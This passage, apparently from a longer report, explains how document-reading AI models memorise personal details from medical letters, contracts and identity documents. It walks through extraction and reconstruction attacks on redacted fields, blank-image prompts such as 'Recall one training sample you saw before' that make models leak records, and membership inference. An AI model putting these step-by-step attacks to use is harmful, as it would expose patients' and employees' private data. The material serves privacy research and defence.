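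Hospitals have similar reasons to use their own files, and staff might do so without permission. *Patient info improperly used in radiology AI research, academic institution says* (Stempniak, 2026) reports an incident that Weill Cornell Medicine in New York discovered on 6 September 2026 and disclosed two months later. People working on radiology research had entered patients' information into AI tools without the patients' permission and against the institution's policies. The data included diagnoses, treatment plans, dates and times of service, names of doctors and facilities, medical record numbers, and the numbers that identify individual scans.

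Weill Cornell stressed that the data contained no patient names, addresses or social security numbers. But anyone with access to the hospital's systems could use a medical record number to find a patient's name, and the visit details could identify some patients, as Pellow's clinic and date could. The institution suspended the research, asked for the data to be deleted, and said that it had found no sign of misuse. It is unclear from Stempniak's account whether any model was trained on the records or only processed them. Deleting the files would be a complete remedy only if no model was trained on them, because a trained model may retain details after the files are deleted.

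### Medical letters and employment contracts

No published audit has counted the medical letters or employment contracts in a training set. The method that worked for résumés would be difficult to repeat for these documents. A résumé often has the word "résumé" at the top, but a discharge letter may begin "Dear Dr Shah" and a contract may be titled "Terms of appointment". Searching for "diagnosis" or "salary" would return mostly health advice and job advertisements.

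The final check, confirming that a document is real, would be harder still. Hong and colleagues could confirm that a résumé was real because its owner had listed the same work history on LinkedIn. Pellow has no public profile that lists her epilepsy, so an auditor who found her letter could not verify it without contacting her or the hospital. An auditor could easily confirm Tarrant's job but would have difficulty confirming his salary.

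Even a perfect search of the same CommonPool sample could miss thousands of documents in the full dataset. Suppose the full dataset contained 3,000 employment contracts. Each would have a one in a thousand chance of being in the sample, so the chance of finding none would be 0.999 to the power of 3,000, or about 5%. An auditor who found no contracts could say with 95% confidence only that the full dataset held fewer than about 3,000. Nobody outside the AI companies has a sample of purchased company files or chatbot uploads to search.

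## Memorisation, and how it differs from reading and guessing

A document model asked for the diagnosis in Joan Pellow's discharge letter can read "epilepsy" on the page, infer it from the lamotrigine prescription, or recall it from training. All three routes give the same answer, so a correct answer does not show which one the model used.

Training on Pellow's letter causes a disclosure only when the model reproduces details it memorised from the letter. A correct guess can still harm her if someone believes it, but a model that had never processed the letter could make the same guess, so deleting the letter from the training set would not prevent it.

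Many current models guess words even when they could read them. In *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*, Lee, Ak and colleagues (2026) altered about 5% of the characters on typed pages and printed the result clearly, so a model could get every word right by reading carefully. Traditional OCR programs never restored the original spelling of scrambled words such as "prbolem". Qwen3.5-4B, a small general model, restored 27% of them, and olmOCR-2-7B, a model specialised in reading documents, restored 59%. Gemini 3 Flash restored none, which shows that a multimodal model can avoid this kind of guessing.

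The guess can also be wrong. In *Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?* (2026), DeepSeek-OCR transcribed "eepetadr", a scrambled "repeated", as "expected". *Seeing is Believing?* (2025) describes models similarly relying on likely wording when identity cards, invoices and prescriptions are hard to read. In *Reading or Guessing?*, Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues (2026) found that similar errors on printed Greek and Arabic pages depended on the image to different degrees, so the output is little help in telling whether a model read the text or guessed it.

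### Training with and without the example

The standard way to isolate memory is to ask what the model would have answered if the example had never been in its training data. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, defined this for classifiers, models that choose a label for each input:

memorisation of example i = Pr(correct on i, trained on all the data) − Pr(correct on i, trained on all the data except i)

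These are probabilities because training involves chance. The weights start at random values, so two runs on the same data produce different models. A score of 1 means a model gets the example right only if it trained on it, and a score of 0 means training on it makes no difference. Feldman suggests calling a label memorised when the score exceeds a fixed value, such as 0.5.

*Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021) applied the idea to text models, where it filters out common knowledge. A model can complete "The capital of France is" whether or not any particular web page was in its training set, so no single page gets a high memorisation score for that fact.

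Feldman also offers an explanation for why models memorise things that occur only once. Large datasets contain many rare kinds of example. A handwritten letter from a small clinic may be the only one of its kind in a training set, and learning the right answer for it may help with the next letter from that clinic. Another unique document may be an outlier that helps with nothing else. No algorithm can distinguish the two cases from a single example, so an accurate algorithm has to fit both. In Feldman's numerical illustration, with 50,000 examples drawn from a typical long-tailed distribution, about 17% of the examples occur once, and an algorithm that fails to fit them has an error rate about seven percentage points above the best achievable.

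Pellow's date of birth doesn't help a model read anyone else's letter, but by this argument the training procedure cannot distinguish it from details that do help. The theory concerns labels from a fixed list, so it applies to generated names and numbers only by analogy.

Measuring the score directly takes a lot of computation, because it means retraining without each example in turn. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, calculate that a dataset of 50,000 examples would need millions of training runs to bring the standard deviation of each estimate below 0.1. They instead trained each model on a random 70% of the data. Some models were therefore trained with any given example and others without it, so they could use the same set of models to estimate every example's score. Even so, they trained 2,000 models for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

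### Hiding the answer first

Feldman's score does not work for document question answering without modification, because a good model can read "epilepsy" on Pellow's letter whether or not it trained on the letter. If 24 out of 25 models in each group answer correctly, the score is 0, even if the models trained on the letter could also recite the diagnosis with the page covered.

This is why Pinto and colleagues blank out every occurrence of the answer before asking. They call an answer extractable if the model still gives it. Their adapted score is:

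extractable memorisation = Pr(model gives the hidden answer, trained on it) − Pr(model gives the hidden answer, not trained on it)

To estimate it, they trained 50 models on random selections of the data, with each test answer included in the training sets of exactly 25 models. The table shows the method applied to three invented results for the Pellow letter.

| Hidden answer | Correct, of 25 trained on it | Correct, of 25 not trained on it | Memorisation score | Simplicity score |
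|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joan Pellow's name | 18 | 0 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Page number | 20 | 19 | 0.04 | 1.56 |
| "Epilepsy", with lamotrigine still visible | 22 | 14 | 0.32 | 1.44 |

Memorisation scores are near zero both for answers that almost every model finds, such as the page number, and for answers that no model finds. The simplicity score distinguishes these cases by adding the two rates instead of subtracting them.

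With 25 models in each group, the estimates are rough. The standard error of the difference is √(p₁(1−p₁)/25 + p₂(1−p₂)/25), where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. It is 0.09 for the name and 0.12 for the page number, so the difference of 0.04 for the page number is indistinguishable from zero.

The trained models reveal the diagnosis more often than the name, but most of them could have worked out the diagnosis from the drug. Training on the letter added 8 correct answers out of 25 for the diagnosis, compared with 18 for the name.

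Most researchers don't have the computing resources for fifty training runs. Fine-tuning Donut once at its highest resolution took 64 A100 graphics processors a full day, so fifty runs would take 3,200 processor-days. For their main results, Pinto and colleagues used a shortcut with only two models, one trained on the test answers and one not. They counted an answer as memorised if the first model gave it and the second did not.

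The shortcut produces both false positives and false negatives. In the invented example, it would count the page number as memorised whenever the trained model was right and the other wrong, which has a probability of 0.80 × 0.24, or about 19%. It would miss the name 28% of the time. When Pinto and colleagues compared the shortcut with the 50-model scores, answers that the untrained model could give had low memorisation scores, as they should. Answers that the shortcut counted as memorised had scores ranging from 0 to 1, but in most cases only models that had trained on the answer could produce it. The counts below are therefore good estimates, though they include some false positives.

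### What Donut, Pix2Struct and PaLI-3 remembered

The 2024 study tested three OCR-free systems: Donut (176 million parameters), Pix2Struct (versions with 282 million and 1.3 billion) and PaLI-3 (5 billion). All were fine-tuned on the DocVQA dataset, whose training set has about 40,000 questions. Pinto and colleagues randomly chose about 5,400 answers on some 1,200 pages, used the dataset's OCR output to find each one, and covered it with a white box. They then checked the results by hand and removed cases where the answer was still legible somewhere or could be inferred from the rest of the page, such as a total below a list of amounts. This left 4,654 hidden answers.

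At its highest resolution, Donut had memorised 63 of them (1.4%), and Pix2Struct had memorised about 94 (2%). The personal details among these were mostly people's names, sensitive places such as travel destinations, and serial numbers of tickets or products. Some occurred only once in the whole training set. PaLI-3, trained at high resolution, revealed no personal details, and most of the hidden answers it gave came from generalisation.

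Without the untrained models, the count of "leaks" would have included page numbers, figure numbers and the names of organisations that recur throughout the archive. The untrained version of PaLI-3 also gave the meanings of acronyms and the properties of chemicals, which it could have learned from the web.

The researchers sorted personal details into places, people, dates, contact details, web addresses, identity numbers, and nationality, religion or politics. They had no category for health or pay, so the results are mainly about identifiers. The 1.4% rate for business documents therefore doesn't measure the chance that a model will reveal Pellow's diagnosis.

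### How much apparent recall is guessing

Recent work on text models suggests that studies without such a comparison can greatly overstate memorisation. In *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested models with up to 13 billion weights in 32 languages. Given the text that came before an email address in the training data, the largest model completed 1.08% of the addresses correctly. But the prompts for those addresses already contained, on average, text matching 90% of the address, compared with 50% for the addresses it missed. Similarly, anyone who knows that Owen Tarrant works at Halden Freight can make a reasonable guess at his email address. When Luo and colleagues limited the overlap between prompt and address, recovery fell almost to zero. However, they did not study fine-tuning, which is how the document models in Pinto's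 study learned their answers.

A model may also score well on dates and postcodes because they follow common patterns. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) used German hospital records among other data. Fine-tuning on the records sometimes made a text model worse at producing such details, but names remained at risk.

Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, propose a test that requires no retraining. It divides the probability a model gives an answer in its own context by the average probability it gives the same answer in other contexts from the training data. Suppose a model gives "epilepsy" a probability of 0.6 on Pellow's covered letter. If the average on other covered letters is 0.02, the ratio is 30, which suggests a link to this specific letter.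 If all the letters come from an epilepsy clinic and the average is 0.5, the ratio is 1.2, and the model is probably giving the usual answer.

By this test, between 55% and 90% of the sequences that earlier methods would have counted as memorised were merely common. The ratio correlated fairly well (0.71) with Feldman's kind of score on 50 sequences. But it would be unreliable for the Pellow letter with lamotrigine left visible. The drug makes "epilepsy" much more likely in that letter than in others, so the ratio would be high even for a model that had never trained on it. The test excludes common answers but not those that can be inferred from the rest of the document, which are frequent in medical documents.

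### Why blurred pages favour memory

Donut's 63 memorised answers at the highest training resolution became 756 at the lowest, or 16% of all the hidden answers.

The training objective explains this. For a one-token answer, the loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives the correct token. The slope of the loss with respect to the model's raw score for that token is p − 1, so its size, 1 − p, measures how hard each training step pushes towards the correct answer. If the model can read "epilepsy" on a sharp scan and gives it a probability of 0.95, the push is only 0.05. If the word is smeared and the probability is 0.02, the push is 0.98, almost twenty times as strong, and it stays strong on every pass through the data until the model links the answer to some feature of the page or question.

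Xu and colleagues found the same tendency in three larger models fine-tuned on identity documents. When they added noise to a small number of the training images, the models more often revealed complete private fields when given an image with no usable text.

How much a model memorises depends on more than image resolution. PaLI-3 typically trains on images of about 1.1 million pixels, compared with almost 5 million for Donut at its highest resolution, but it memorised less. It also read most accurately of the three models, with an accuracy score of 87.6 on the benchmark, against 76.6 for the best version of Pix2Struct and 67.5 for the best Donut. Pinto and colleagues suggest that PaLI-3 had less need to memorise because of its extensive pre-training. A developer who shrinks scans to save computing time is therefore likely to get a model that reads less accurately and memorises more, though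 how much more depends on how well the model could read to begin with.

### Details that occur once and details that recur

Repetition generally makes memorisation more likely in both text models and image generators, but some of the personal details recovered from Donut and Pix2Struct were not repeated in the training data.

In *Privacy-Aware Document Visual Question Answering*, Tito, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a model on invoices, using both OCR text and page images. The same company's name and address recur across invoices, and the dataset has an average of almost six documents per company. They then removed every clue to the company's name from the text and image of other invoices and asked the model for the name. It answered correctly for 3.55% of invoices from companies in its training data and 0.17% of those from other companies. When they counted only answers given with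 at least 90% confidence, the rates were 4.66% and zero.

Pinto and colleagues regard this as generalisation, because a model can learn a company's layout and logo from some invoices and use them to name the company on an invoice it has never processed. Tito and colleagues call it memorisation. They disagree about what to leave out of the training data when making the comparison. Suppose a hospital trains a model on ten letters about Pellow. Leaving out one letter makes almost no difference, since the other nine still connect her name with epilepsy, so each letter scores close to zero. Leaving out all ten could produce a score of 0.7. Under Feldman's definition, applied one document at a time, the model would have memorised nothing about Pellow, even though it could recite her diagnosis. Assessing the risk to her privacy requires a comparison with a model trained on none of her letters.

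### Why the question mattered more than the picture

In the main test, the person asking had the exact training question and the original page with only the answer missing. Pinto and colleagues then took away parts of this information.

| What the model received | Donut: memorised answers recovered | Pix2Struct: memorised answers recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original page without the answer, exact question | 63 | about 94 |
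| Original page without any text, exact question | 26 | 27 |
| Unrelated page, exact question | 4 | 21 |
| Blank image, exact question | 0 | 0 |
| Original page without the answer, unrelated question | 0 | 0 |

When all the text was removed from a page, leaving the layout, logos and pictures, the personal details that models could still recover were mostly ones that occurred more than six times in the training data. Recovering a detail that occurred once therefore usually depended on the words around it. When shown an unrelated page, models could still produce a few answers from the exact question alone, including area codes, people's names and document dates, none of which occurred more than twice in training.

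Rewording the question also reduced recovery considerably. For instance, a language model reworded "What is the address shown in the document?" as a request for the street name and city. Several details that occurred only once were still recovered, including names, ticket numbers and travel destinations.

Changing the image reduced recovery less than changing the question did, so an attacker could work from a slightly rotated photocopy. Pinto and colleagues halved and doubled the brightness, rotated the page by 5 or 10 degrees and shifted it by up to 100 pixels. Rotation and shifting reduced recovery more than brightness did, which suggests that the model's recall depends partly on where things are on the page.

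The question probably matters because several training examples share each page image, and only the question specifies which answer to give. Many DocVQA questions also contain an unusual name or phrase from the page, which can identify a single document. The zero in the table's last row is weaker evidence than it appears, because a model given an unrelated question normally responds to that question, whatever it has memorised about the page.

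A hospital might attach the question "What is the diagnosis?" to every letter in a training set, so it is not a key of this kind. The question alone could not lead to Pellow, so the model would need something on the page, such as her name. But an attacker could easily guess the wording.

### How far the 2024 results reach

Pinto and colleagues describe their main test as a worst case, though a plausible one. Few people have a copy of someone's letter that lacks only the fact they want, but an employer might receive a discharge letter with the diagnosis blacked out, and others might have a redacted copy from a court file. For standard forms and identity cards, an attacker can imitate much of the page. The attacker also faces a problem that the researchers did not, because a model that has not retained the diagnosis may still produce a wrong one that can look just as convincing.

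The models were small even by 2024 standards, and all of them had been fine-tuned on these documents. PaLI-3's results suggested that larger models might leak less. A change to the training data, described in the section on training and unlearning methods, stopped nearly all the leakage.

Later work on larger models is less reassuring. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling Privacy Risks in Multi-modal Large Language Models*, fine-tuned five models on 1,000 images containing invented personal details, including job applications, loan applications and the US form for verifying a new employee's right to work. They then showed each model a different form and asked it for another email address, phone number or social security number from memory. Idefics2 succeeded in 33% of the direct requests for email addresses, 27% for phone numbers and 15% for social security numbers. Lucky guesses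 can't explain the 15%, because an invented social security number has nine digits that can't be worked out from the rest of the form.

LLaVA-1.5, another of the five, revealed nothing in response to direct requests, but it refused at least 99% of them. Chen and colleagues had told the models to refuse if privacy prevented an answer, and a refusal doesn't show whether the model has memorised the number. Xu and colleagues gave models the routine task of filling in fields. In their experiments, LLaVA-1.5 leaked far more than Idefics2 after both were trained on the same set of identity cards and passports.

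The format of the training examples also affected the results. In their main method, Chen and colleagues trained Idefics2 to describe each form in a sentence. When they trained it on questions and answers instead, the success rate of direct requests rose from 15% to 41% for social security numbers but fell from 33% to 17% for email addresses.

Size by itself seems to help a model remember. Wen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Cross-Modality Memorization in Vision-Language Models*, taught versions of Google's Gemma 3 with 4, 12 and 27 billion weights the names of 100 invented people from pictures or written descriptions. The larger the model, the more names it recalled. This is compatible with PaLI-3's good results. The names were not written on the pictures, so the larger models could not substitute better reading for memory, though they could on a legible page.

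The same study found that models could also recall names learned from pictures when given written descriptions, though less reliably. The pictures were portraits, and the models had been deliberately taught the names, so it is uncertain how well the result carries over to scanned letters. If it does, someone could extract a detail learned from a page image by typing a description, without having a copy of the page.

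Most of the text on a page is never the answer to a training question. In *Watch Out Your Album!*, Ju, Hua and colleagues (2025) tested whether models retain such text by adding invented usernames and ID numbers to training images whose questions were unrelated to them. After training, they showed the models images with only a username and asked for the ID number. Qwen-VL, which has about 7 billion weights, never gave the right one. But a simple classifier trained on its internal activations could distinguish usernames in the training set from new ones more than 90% of the time.

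That figure is less striking than it sounds, because each group had only five usernames and a classifier could reach 85.5% on a model that had never trained on them, since they were visible in the images. The evidence suggests a faint trace of text that was irrelevant to the training task, detectable only by someone with access to the model's internal workings. Ju and colleagues found that training on larger batches of images reduced the effect of such text on each update to the weights.

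## Recovering hidden and linked fields from a trained model

An attacker with white-box access has a copy of a model's weights and can measure anything the model computes. With black-box access, the attacker can only submit inputs and read the answers, as a customer of a commercial service does. Xu and colleagues used black-box access to extract names with matching document numbers from models fine-tuned on identity documents, but the details belonged to a few dozen people they had not chosen. Dentan and colleagues assumed white-box access and tried to recover particular hidden fields, such as the date on a given receipt, but succeeded only occasionally.

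### Identity records from images without text

Relational leakage occurs when a model outputs two or more fields that belong to the same person in the training data. To measure it, Xu and colleagues fine-tuned three general multimodal models, LLaVA-1.5, xGen-Phi3 and Idefics2, to fill in five fields from identity documents. For each of three datasets, they trained a separate copy of each model on 5,000 documents. They then gave the models images with no readable fields, such as portraits cropped from the documents, along with the usual instruction to extract the fields. Ideally, a model would have left every field empty.

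The fields counted as private were family name, given name and document number. An output was a leak if at least two of the three matched the same training record, so a matching full name such as "Owen Tarrant" was a leak even without the document number. The table gives the share of outputs that were leaks, counting only exact matches.

| Model | DocXPand-25k | IDNet | IDNet with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
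| LLaVA-1.5 | 83.5% | 0.4% | 34.6% |
| xGen-Phi3 | 21.5% | 1.1% | 12.0% |
| Idefics2 | 18.9% | 0.1% | 30.0% |

Counting near matches, with a similarity threshold of 0.8, raises LLaVA-1.5's leak rate on the clean IDNet documents from 0.4% to 91.0%. The similarity score is twice the number of matching characters divided by the combined length of the two strings, so "Tarrent" scores 12/14, or 0.86, against "Tarrant". Nearly all of the outputs counted at this threshold resembled a training record without reproducing one, so the exact-match rates are a better measure of what the models reveal.

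Xu and colleagues created the "noise" in the third dataset by shrinking a small number of the IDNet images and placing each in the top left corner of a white canvas, which made the print harder to read. The leak rate rose in all three models, which fits the earlier finding that Donut memorised more at lower resolutions. The rate may also have risen because the models were trained to produce a full record from a mostly white image, which is almost exactly the task in the leak test.

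### High rates and few people

In a further test, Xu and colleagues gave 1,000 unrelated photographs to LLaVA-1.5, and 95.5% of the outputs leaked personal details. But those 955 outputs covered only 32 people, so each person came up about 30 times on average. With 1,000 portraits cropped from identity documents, only 82.5% of the outputs leaked details, but they covered 55 people.

The rate measures how often the model reveals somebody's details, so a model that answered every image with the same training record would score 100% while exposing only one person. The 32 people are 0.6% of the 5,000 in the training set, and the 55 are 1.1%.

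The risk therefore varies widely among people in the training set. Most people's records never appeared in these tests, but the rest are seriously exposed because a stranger could get their records by uploading a holiday photograph.

The counts are also minimums, because the model had evidently retained more records than the first test revealed. When Xu and colleagues tried to remove the leaks with an existing unlearning method, the share of outputs that revealed a given name with its document number fell from 64.2% to 42.8%, but the number of different people exposed rose from 62 to 90.

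### Invented people and fifteen passes

None of these leaks exposed a real person, because the personal details in both datasets were made up. For *DocXPand-25k*, Lerouge, Betmont and colleagues (2024) filled nine fictitious designs for identity cards, residence permits and passports with randomly generated details. They pasted the results over real documents in photographs and scans, and two annotators checked every image for leftover personal information. For *IDNet*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2024) filled templates of real American and European documents with computer-generated faces, names and numbers.

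Invented data suits this kind of experiment because a random document number can't have been on the web when developers pre-trained the model. If the number has eight digits, a blind guess would match one of 5,000 records about once in 20,000 attempts, and the name would also have to be right. LLaVA-1.5's 64.2% rate for given names with document numbers after training on DocXPand-25k is therefore strong evidence of memorization.

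Names alone are weaker evidence, especially in IDNet. For its American documents, Guan and colleagues asked ChatGPT for 50 first names for each combination of ethnic group and sex, and 50 last names for each ethnic group. That allows at most 2,500 full names per combination. If 1,000 of them were in the training set, a model that paired first and last names at random would match a training record 40% of the time. The very low rates on clean IDNet suggest that chance matches were rare there. But Xu and colleagues give no count of different people for the noisy version, so a few chance matches, repeated many times, could account for part of the rise to 34.6%.

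A control group would show whether a model recalled personal data or guessed it. *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data* (2026), a study of text models and Enron email addresses, included decoy addresses that the models had never encountered. The models never produced a decoy, so the real addresses they gave came from memory. Xu and colleagues report no such control.

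The Enron study also found that further training on facts that contained no personal data made the memorised addresses easier to extract. A developer who tests a model for leaks and then continues training it should test it again.

The 15 passes through the training data probably raised the rates for identity documents, because the target answer put the name and number side by side on every pass. Xu and colleagues report that the model's answers on ordinary test documents were then at least 85% similar to the correct ones, but they don't report whether fewer passes would have been enough. The model for Bangladeshi land registers needed only one pass, though over a much larger collection. The 83.5% figure may therefore reflect heavy fine-tuning on a small set more than the general behavior of document models.

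### Blank images in 2024 and 2026

Pinto and colleagues found that Donut and Pix2Struct leaked nothing when a plain black, white or grey image replaced the page. In 2026, Xu and colleagues found that some models leaked a great deal when given blank images. They combined the images with 1,300 different written prompts, and LLaVA-1.5 trained on DocXPand-25k had a leak rate of 64.4%.

| Prompt given with a blank image | LLaVA-1.5 | xGen-Phi3 | Idefics2 |
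|---|---|---|---|
| A general request, such as "Recall one training sample you saw before" | 95.3% | 0.7% | 0% |
| A request for the document number of a named person | 81.8% | 0% | 0% |
| A record with some fields filled in | 28.4% | 4.0% | 0% |

LLaVA-1.5 leaked most when the prompt named nobody. It seems more likely that the model defaulted to one of a few records whenever the image contained nothing to read than that it looked up the person in the prompt, since more information about that person should have helped a lookup. The result also depends heavily on the training data, since the copy of LLaVA-1.5 trained on clean IDNet leaked nothing for any of these prompts.

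The two studies also defined success differently. Pinto and colleagues wanted the answer to a specific question about a specific page, so another person's name would have counted as a failure. The 2026 study accepted anyone's record.

The models were also trained differently. The 2024 models learned to answer tens of thousands of varied questions, and the researchers stopped their training early. The 2026 models learned only to fill in the same few fields, over a fixed 15 passes through the data. A model that always had to produce a complete record when instructed was never trained to leave it empty. Pinto and colleagues suggest another reason, that plain images were too unlike the training data to trigger memorized answers. No experiment has yet varied these factors one at a time.

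### A blank page at the hospital

Suppose a hospital fine-tunes a model on 5,000 discharge letters, including Joan Pellow's, to extract each patient's name, date of birth, diagnosis and medication. A clerk then scans the blank side of a sheet by mistake. If the model behaves like LLaVA-1.5, it may return "Joan Pellow, 9 April 1957, epilepsy, lamotrigine". The clerk has then learned Pellow's diagnosis without attacking the model, and may file it under another patient's name.

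An employer who wants to know about Pellow would gain little from submitting blank pages, because the model would probably return other patients' records. If Halden Freight trains a model on the contracts of its 60 staff, however, an employee who submitted blank pages might see only a few salaries, but they would be those of colleagues the employee knows. Xu and colleagues did not vary the size of the training set, so it is uncertain whether a model trained on 60 contracts would reveal a larger share of them.

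Diagnoses and salaries also differ from document numbers because many people can share the same one. Many patients have epilepsy, for example, so a model could pair Pellow's name with another patient's diagnosis and be right by accident, or pair it with the wrong diagnosis. The two-out-of-three test would miss both problems if it counted only her first and last names.

### Filling in a redacted field

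A reconstruction attack tries to recover text that is hidden in a document. Suppose someone has Tarrant's employment contract with the salary blacked out, and also has a model that Halden Freight fine-tuned on the original. Dentan and colleagues developed an attack for this situation and tested it on LayoutLM and BROS, two similar models that work from words and their positions.

After fine-tuning for field extraction, these models only label words, so an attacker can't prompt them to output a hidden salary. The attacker can instead fill the gap in the document with a guess and measure the model's loss on the correct labels. The attack assumes that this loss will be especially low when the guess matches the words that were there during training.

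The attacker must know how many tokens the hidden field contains. This is realistic for a card number with a fixed format, and for other fields the attacker can roughly estimate the count from the width of the black bar. If "48,250" is split into the three tokens "48", "," and "250", the attack on the first token works as follows.

1. A helper model, which the attacker has trained on similar documents, proposes the 128 most plausible tokens for the gap. Without this step, the attack often picks absurd words. In one case, "paranoia" gave a low loss in a date field.
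2. The attacker puts each of the 128 candidates into the contract in turn, runs Halden Freight's model and records the loss.
3. The attacker converts the losses into probabilities and combines them with the helper's probabilities.
4. The attacker draws a token from the most probable candidates, puts it in the gap and moves on to the next position.

In the third step, the attack gives each candidate a score of 2 − (its loss ÷ the median loss). If the median loss is 0.00004 and the loss for "48" is 0.00001, "48" scores 1.75, while a typical candidate scores 1. A softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by dividing them by a constant, called the temperature, and taking exponentials. With a temperature of 0.3, "48" becomes e^(0.75/0.3), or about 12, times as probable as a typical candidate. The attack then takes a weighted geometric mean of this probability and the helper model's,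 so a candidate scores well only if both models give it a high probability.

In the fuller version of the attack, the attacker makes eight attempts at each field and keeps the most credible one. The attacker then ranks the results for all the fields, using a score like those used in membership inference, to focus on the most likely ones.

### How many fields the attack recovered

Dentan and colleagues ran these tests on 75 real forms from the tobacco archives and 263 real shop receipts. They tried to recover almost 800 fields from each set, including names, dates and amounts. The table shows the best results for three combinations of model and training task.

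| Model and training task | Documents | Exact, all fields | Exact, most confident 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| BROS, predicting missing words | Forms | 4.1% | 15.4% |
| LayoutLM, predicting missing words | Receipts | 3.2% | 22.5% |
| LayoutLM, extracting fields | Receipts | 2.0% | 15.0% |

The two main recovery rates, 4.1% and 22.5%, come from different models. The 4.1% rate is about 32 of 777 fields. The helper model alone recovered 6 fields (0.77%), so most of the successes depended on the target model. The 22.5% rate is 9 of the 40 fields about which the attack was most confident, compared with 1 of 40 for the helper.

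Both models had been fine-tuned to predict missing words. Dentan and colleagues call this setting unrealistic because companies fine-tune these models to extract fields. It also suits the attack, which has the model fill in gaps as it was trained to do. The last row is closer to practice. It shows a LayoutLM model trained on an extraction task, where the attack got 6 of 40 answers right. This was the attack's best result against 20 such models. For each of the other 19, it got no more than 5% of its most confident answers right.

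Some of the recovered names and dates occurred only once in the training data. The attack also worked before the model was overtrained. In one test on forms, it beat the helper model after 12 passes through the data, while the trained model's loss on other forms kept falling until the 60th pass. Stopping training early, as Pinto and colleagues did, therefore limits this kind of memorization but does not prevent it.

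The page image made LayoutLM more vulnerable when the model was trained to predict missing words. On average across four accuracy measures, the attack outperformed the helper by 30% against models that used the image and by 8% against models that did not. When Dentan and colleagues replaced the image with random noise, the 30% advantage shrank to 4%. The image had no consistent effect on the vulnerability of models trained to extract fields.

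### What the attacker would need

The 22.5% figure applies to an attacker who has hundreds of redacted fields and will accept whichever ones the model has memorized best, as a fraudster with a stack of redacted loan applications might. For an attacker who wants only Tarrant's salary, the chance of recovering it is closer to the rate for all fields, between 2% and 4% in the best cases, and even a confident answer is more likely to be wrong than right.

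The rest of the document may also reveal the answer, as lamotrigine can reveal Pellow's diagnosis. If the contract still shows monthly pay of £4,020.83, anyone can multiply it by twelve to get the annual salary. The comparison with the helper model is meant to exclude such cases, because the helper is given the same clues but was never trained on the document.

The attacker also needs similar documents to train the helper. The attack on receipts failed with a helper trained on tobacco forms, and it was weaker when the helper's training receipts included none from 2018, the year of about half the receipts in the dataset. Standard employment contracts are easy to find online, but discharge letters are harder to get for anyone who doesn't work in a hospital.

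Dentan and colleagues classify their attack as white-box because it needs so many measurements. Recovering a three-token salary takes 128 × 3 × 8, or 3,072, runs of the target model. An attacker with the weights can do this with little compute, since the experiments took about a minute and a half per field on a tenth of an A100 graphics processor. A commercial service could notice someone submitting thousands of almost identical contracts, and most services would not return the loss. The researchers therefore advise companies not to publish the weights of models trained on sensitive data, and to hide confidence scores and block repetitive queries when they offer a model as a service.

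Some services fall between white-box and black-box access because they report the probability of each token in an answer. Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models*, used such probabilities to attack text models fine-tuned on medical and legal conversations containing invented personal details. Their method collects complete candidate answers, such as whole dates of birth, and compares how probable each one is after "The date of birth of Joan Pellow is" and after "The date of birth is". A common date is probable after both prompts, so the method favours dates that become more probable when the prompt includes her name.

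The attackers in these experiments had anything from the person's name alone to the whole conversation with the personal details removed. Even a little context, such as a short summary of the person's symptoms, could substantially improve recovery. Pellow's neighbour, who knows about her seizures, would therefore have an advantage over a stranger. Unlike the attack on LayoutLM, this one doesn't require a copy of the letter.

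When an attack does depend on the rest of the document, a redacted copy can be as useful to the attacker as the model. Dentan and colleagues therefore advise against sharing redacted versions of training documents. For text models, *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* similarly assumes that the attacker has de-identified health records and can only send queries. If Pellow's hospital gave outside researchers her letter with the diagnosis removed, and later released a model trained on the original, it would have supplied both things the attack requires.

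## Finding out whether a document was used in training

Membership inference is an attempt to tell whether a particular document was in a model's training data. The tester already has the document and gets only a yes-or-no answer, so the test recovers no hidden text. However, reconstruction attacks can use similar scores to rank guesses at hidden text.

Confirming that a document was used in training can reveal a diagnosis that the document doesn't mention. Suppose an HIV clinic trains a model on letters to its patients, and an employer has one of them, a page of routine blood results that mentions neither the clinic nor the virus. If the employer can show that the page was in the training set, they learn that the patient probably has HIV. *Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* (2016) argues more generally that membership in the training data of a disease model can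 reveal that a person has the disease. The inference is weaker if the clinic also trained on letters to people who tested negative.

Confirming that Joan Pellow's discharge letter was used in training would tell an attacker little new, because anyone able to run the test can already read "epilepsy" on the page. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (2025) notes that the attacker must already know something about the person, and that the test would be far more concerning if it worked with much less information.

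Tests for whether a person's data is in a dataset are older than document models. *Understanding Membership Inferences on Well-Generalized Learning Models* (2018) describes an early case in genetics, in which researchers used a study's published summary statistics to tell whether someone whose genome they had had taken part. The US National Institutes of Health then removed such statistics from public websites.

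### How DocMIA works

DocMIA (Nguyen et al., 2025) tests models that answer questions about document images. A tester with white-box access would apply it to the Pellow letter as follows.

1. Take one question about the letter and its correct answer, such as "What is the diagnosis?" and "epilepsy".
2. Starting from the model's original weights, fine-tune it on this one example until the loss stops improving, for at most 200 steps.
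3. Record the number of steps, the quality of the model's answers along the way, and how far the weights moved.
4. Restore the original weights and repeat with the next question, up to a maximum of ten.
5. Summarise each measurement across the questions by its average, minimum, maximum and median.
6. Do the same for every other document under test, then use a clustering algorithm to sort the documents into two groups. The group with less movement is the predicted training set.

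The distance in step 3 is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in the weights. If only two weights changed, by 0.03 and 0.04, the distance would be 0.05. To save computing time, the tester can adjust a single layer of the model, or adjust the pixels of the page image instead of the weights.

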